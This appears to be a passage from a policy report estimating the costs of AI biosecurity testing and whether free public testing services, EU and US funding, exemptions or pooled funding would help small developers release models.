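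Academic groups and hobbyists who publish small models for free are more like the app developers. They have little money, expect little or no revenue from any one model, and can easily choose not to release it. If a future law required them to buy the $150,000 package, the number of new models could fall sharply, as the number of new apps did.

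## Would public provision change who can enter?

Free biosecurity testing would bring few new developers into the market under today's rules, because most smaller developers can already release a model without paying for tests. It could matter to open-weight start-ups if a law required each of them to run a laboratory trial, and to academic groups if their funders insisted on restricted access. A modest public service would cost about $5.5 million a year, and safety is a better reason to fund it than market entry.

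### Three conditions

Public provision means that a government or a nonprofit supplies tests or safeguards free or below cost. It lets in a developer that would otherwise stay out only if three things are true:

1. The developer would otherwise have to pay, because a law, customer, investor or funder insists on the work.
2. The cost is what stops it, and not a lack of computing, staff, customers or time.
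3. The service covers that cost.

Free tests don't affect whether a start-up can enter if the law exempts it and its customers don't ask about biology. They also won't enable a start-up to enter if it can't afford enough computing to train its model. A free benchmark is of little use to a university group that can't pay for hosting.

### Which costs can an outside body take over?

One benchmark or laboratory trial can serve many developers, so sharing it lowers the total cost. A public team can also do expert assessments, but it has to repeat most of the work for each model, so public provision mainly shifts the cost from developers to taxpayers or donors.

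An outside body could also supply two things that small developers struggle to get. It could give approved start-ups the dangerous prompts they need to train a classifier, and it could run the retraining test on open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model would have to hand over its parameters before release, but it plans to publish them anyway, so it has less to lose than a company that keeps its model secret.

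The firm would still bear other costs, such as its engineers' time, computing for the classifier and the review of flagged requests. A government could cover these expenses with a grant but couldn't easily do the work itself. No testing service can bring back biology customers who leave because the model refuses harmless questions.

The table estimates how much of each developer's first-year bill a generous free service would remove. The service would cover all the basic testing except $12,000 of the developer's own engineering. It would also provide a laboratory trial, the retraining test, and the data and red-teaming for a classifier, but not the $800,000 of engineering in the fuller version.

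| Illustrative developer | What it would buy | Full bill | Free service removes | Developer still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group with a biological AI model | Risk assessment and a year of restricted access | $147,000 | $12,000 (8%) | $135,000 |
| Open-weight start-up | Basic testing, trial, data filtering, retraining test | $2.1–3.5 million | $2.1–3.0 million (88–99%) | $18,000–$432,000 |
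| Start-up near the frontier | Basic testing, trial, classifier | $3.15 million | $2.3 million (74%) | $0.8 million |
| Frontier developer | The same | $3.15 million | $2.3 million (74%) | $0.8 million |

A real public service would probably offer less. If it covered only basic testing, it would cut a developer's costs by 92% for the $150,000 package but by about 4% for a full programme.

### Verdicts for the four developers

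| Illustrative developer | Would it otherwise have to pay? | Is cost what stops it? | Would the service cover the cost? | Does entry change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group with a biological AI model | Only if a funder, journal or university insists | Quite possibly | The assessment, but not hosting | Not today |
| Open-weight start-up | Not by law, but perhaps to win a customer | Rarely for basic testing, often for a full programme | Nearly all of it | Not today, but yes if it had to run its own trial |
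| Start-up near the frontier | Yes, if it passes the EU threshold | Probably not | About three quarters | No |
| Frontier developer | Yes | No | About three quarters | No |

The open-weight start-up has the most to gain. In the earlier example, the expected profits of $10 million projects were spread evenly between zero and $5 million. A full bill of $2.1 million to $3.5 million would make 42–69% of those projects unprofitable, and the free service would cut that to 9% at most. But this assumes that each start-up must have its own trial, which no law requires. A regulator that accepted a share of a pooled trial instead would remove most of the problem without spending any public money.

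A service that only tests models would cover little of the academic group's bill, because hosting and user checks make up 92% of it. If a funder demanded restricted access, the group might be unable to release its model. Other scientists' access could then depend on free hosting, perhaps at the national laboratories that Rivera suggests.

An extra $2.3 million would help the start-up near the frontier, but it is small compared with the company's $100 million training budget. The start-up might gain more from a guaranteed date with an assessor than from a free assessment.

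### What public money buys now

In 2025 the European Commission announced a tender worth €9.08 million for outside help with AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It had six lots. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the planned value of each:

| Lot | Planned value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
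| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Social risks such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's formal call for bids that July, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), put the total at €9.33 million, so the lots may have changed slightly.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the first lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors include GovAI and EquiStamp, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The final contract price does not appear to be public. At the planned value, the group would get €600,000 a year for three years to cover four kinds of weapon. The total, about $1.9 million at the exchange rate used earlier, would pay for one trial like Active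 Site's and nothing else. The contract allows for uplift studies on demand, but they will have to be much smaller.

The money is for enforcement, not for helping start-ups. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice says contractors will help the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, to monitor developers and evaluate their models. The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model. The contractors will also write new tests that the Commission will keep private. Secrecy makes sense because developers could train their models to pass a published test, but it also prevents start-ups from using the tests to prepare. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) also describes the firm's work on the tender's social-risks lot as support for enforcement.

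Start-ups might still benefit from the standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments that the contractors have to produce. If the Commission published these, a small developer would have a better idea of how much testing is enough.

The EU has also planned a different kind of help for small firms. The European Commission's *Tender Specifications* for another contract include a chatbot to guide start-ups and other small businesses through the AI Act. The Commission has also sought a pilot for AI testing facilities, but these would help national authorities check products already on the market.

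The Commission also has its own staff. Its AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At an assumed $200,000 each, those 40 people would cost $8 million a year, far more than the yearly value of the contract.

In the United States, a centre in the Commerce Department, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is responsible for testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year for all its work, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The American government's earlier award to SecureBio came from CAISI, but the amount does not appear to be public.

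CAISI may get more funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, partly to test for chemical and biological threats. The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill discussed earlier, would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. A House committee also advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

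The UK doesn't appear to have published the price of a biological testing contract. The nearest figure is for cybersecurity. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's contract register, lists £293,151 (then roughly $370,000) for about 12 weeks of evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice. That is slightly more than the high estimate for an outside biological assessment. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a broader contract, worth up to £5.3 million over about five months, for research and development consultancy at the AI Safety Institute.

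These bodies concentrate on the most capable models. No government appears to offer a biological test that any start-up can book.

### What a modest service would cost

Suppose a public body assessed 20 general-purpose models a year, ran one shared trial, and kept its benchmarks up to date. It would do the benchmarking and red-teaming as part of each assessment, so its cost per model would be lower than the price of a basic package. The figures come from the earlier estimates, except the management rate, which is an assumption.

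| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 20 model assessments at $99,000 each | $1.98 million |
| One laboratory trial | $1.9 million |
| One new benchmark | $0.4 million |
| Ten risk assessments of biological AI models at $12,000 each | $0.12 million |
| Management, security and legal advice at 25% | $1.1 million |
| **Total** | **$5.5 million** |

A second trial each year would raise the total to $7.9 million. The basic version would take half of CAISI's current budget, or a fifth of the one requested for 2027.

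Whether the service saves more than it costs depends on what developers would have bought without it. If all 20 would have bought basic testing and a share of a yearly trial, and ten academic groups would have paid for risk assessments, together they would save $4.8 million, a little less than the service costs. If a law had forced each of the 20 to run its own trial, the savings would be about $41 million. Under present rules, perhaps five of the 20 would have paid for basic testing and none for a trial, in which case developers would save only $690,000, an eighth of the service's cost.

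Adding public funding for model hosting and small retraining tests might do more to help developers enter than anything in the table. The developers concerned can rarely do this work themselves. Hosting ten academic models would cost up to $1.35 million in the first year, and probably less if they shared software and user checks. Ten small retraining tests would cost about $520,000.

The service would also need about seven full-time specialists to carry out 20 assessments, assuming five specialists spend three weeks on each model, and this doesn't include work on the trial. According to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, has warned that EU member states are losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies. Even with enough money, the service might struggle to fill these jobs.

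### Safety reasons to pay for it

The simplest argument for public provision is that it avoids duplication. If 20 developers each ran a laboratory trial, they would together spend $38 million answering much the same question. Companies could organise a shared trial, but each has a reason to let the others pay for it and then read the results. A government can fund the trial and publish the findings.

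Public provision could also make evaluations more independent. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that companies have a conflict of interest when they write tests for their own products. Outside evaluators can have one too, because they may be tempted to give favourable results to win repeat business. A public body with its own budget doesn't face that temptation, though it can come under political pressure. ABC News reports that the American centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that it has no permanent head. A start-up's customers might not put much trust in tests from such a body.

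Public bodies can also use classified information about weapons, which few private evaluators can see, but this advantage is limited. Thurnherr and colleagues note that much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance, since testers can measure how well a model explains methods or finds faults in an experiment without secret material. The classified part could be a small addition to tests that outside specialists write.

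The most persuasive reason for public provision is that a public body can test models whose makers would never pay for testing. It can download an open-weight model and assess it for about $99,000 without the developer's cooperation. The budget request for CAISI includes analysing leading Chinese models, and the review described earlier found no mention of outside testing for DeepSeek or Alibaba. A dangerous model can't be recalled after release, but the public body can use test results to warn DNA suppliers and health agencies about what attackers might now be able to do. The results also show how much risk a start-up's new model would add to what is already available.

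### Waiting lists and weaker incentives

A free service with one team could easily become a bottleneck. Suppose each assessment takes three weeks and the team can do 16 a year. If models arrive at random, a standard formula gives the average wait before an assessment starts:

Average wait = assessment time × share of time busy / (2 × share of time free)

The average wait is 4.5 weeks when the team is busy three quarters of the time, and 10.5 weeks when it is busy seven eighths of the time. A start-up that spends $500,000 a month would spend about $520,000 during the shorter wait and $1.2 million during the longer one. Free basic testing would save it only $138,000, or a little over eight days of spending.

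If a release depends on the test result and a private assessor could start at once, a start-up should pay for the test rather than wait more than about a week for a free one. Appointments would help, because developers usually know roughly when a model will be ready. A second public testing team would help more, but the teams would be idle more often, which officials may find hard to justify in a budget. Small developers could also end up at the back of the queue, behind developers with more capable models.

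Free testing would also subsidise companies that don't need it. If 12 of the 20 models came from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, about $1.2 million of the assessment money would go to them, a trivial sum for companies of that size. The service could instead charge large companies the full price and test small developers' models free.

A harder problem is that developers might do less evaluation themselves. A start-up that expects a free assessment may not hire a biologist, and its managers may stop looking for problems after a good result. An assessor who has a model for three weeks can miss problems that the people who trained it would notice. The service could reduce this risk by asking for the developer's own benchmark results first and by refusing to certify any model as safe. Some developers would then find the service less useful, because their customers want a certificate.

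A bad result could even keep a start-up out of the market. METR notes that recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and advises companies to start building one before a trial shows they need it. A start-up that learns just before launch that its model gives dangerous help has to delay the release, pay for safeguards the service doesn't supply, or abandon the release. That may well be the right outcome for public safety, but it makes entry harder.

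### Exemptions, pooled funding and cheaper computing

An exemption eliminates the costs a law would impose on a developer, and it costs the government almost nothing. For example, the Great American AI Act would require only large developers to pay for audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The state laws already spare smaller developers most duties, so exemptions have removed most of the barriers to entry that public provision could remove.

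The drawback is that an exempt developer's model might go untested, however dangerous it is. A law could instead require small developers to submit their most capable models for testing at the government's expense. Public provision would then have a much clearer effect on entry, because lawmakers could extend testing to small firms without making them pay for it.

Pooled industry funding would move the cost to the companies best able to pay it. Thurnherr and colleagues say there is a case for AI companies to pay most of the cost of evaluations, because they gain the most from advanced models. The $10 million to $50 million fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would pay for the modest service about two to nine times over, although it would have to cover other dangers too. If contributions were set at 0.05% of capital spending, a start-up that bought $1 million of hardware would owe only $500.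 A government or an independent board would have to decide how to spend the money, so that the large companies paying for the fund didn't choose the tests.

Subsidised computing would reduce a much bigger cost. If computing takes half of the open-weight start-up's $10 million budget, a discount of about 3% would save it as much as free basic testing. The US National Science Foundation has started a $100 million programme for regional AI infrastructure, with ten hubs at first (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). It is also setting up a centre to widen researchers' access to computing (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). These schemes are mainly for researchers, so they would help the academic group more than a start-up.

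These sums would buy little training, however. At $2 per chip-hour, the $5.5 million that would fund the public service for a year would buy 2.75 million chip-hours, a third of what Ai2 used to develop Olmo 3. Cheaper computing also lets developers build more models without helping them find out whether those models are dangerous. When a funder provides computing to an academic group building a biological model, it could add $12,000 to the award for an expert risk assessment, which would raise the cost of a $1 million project by 1.2%.
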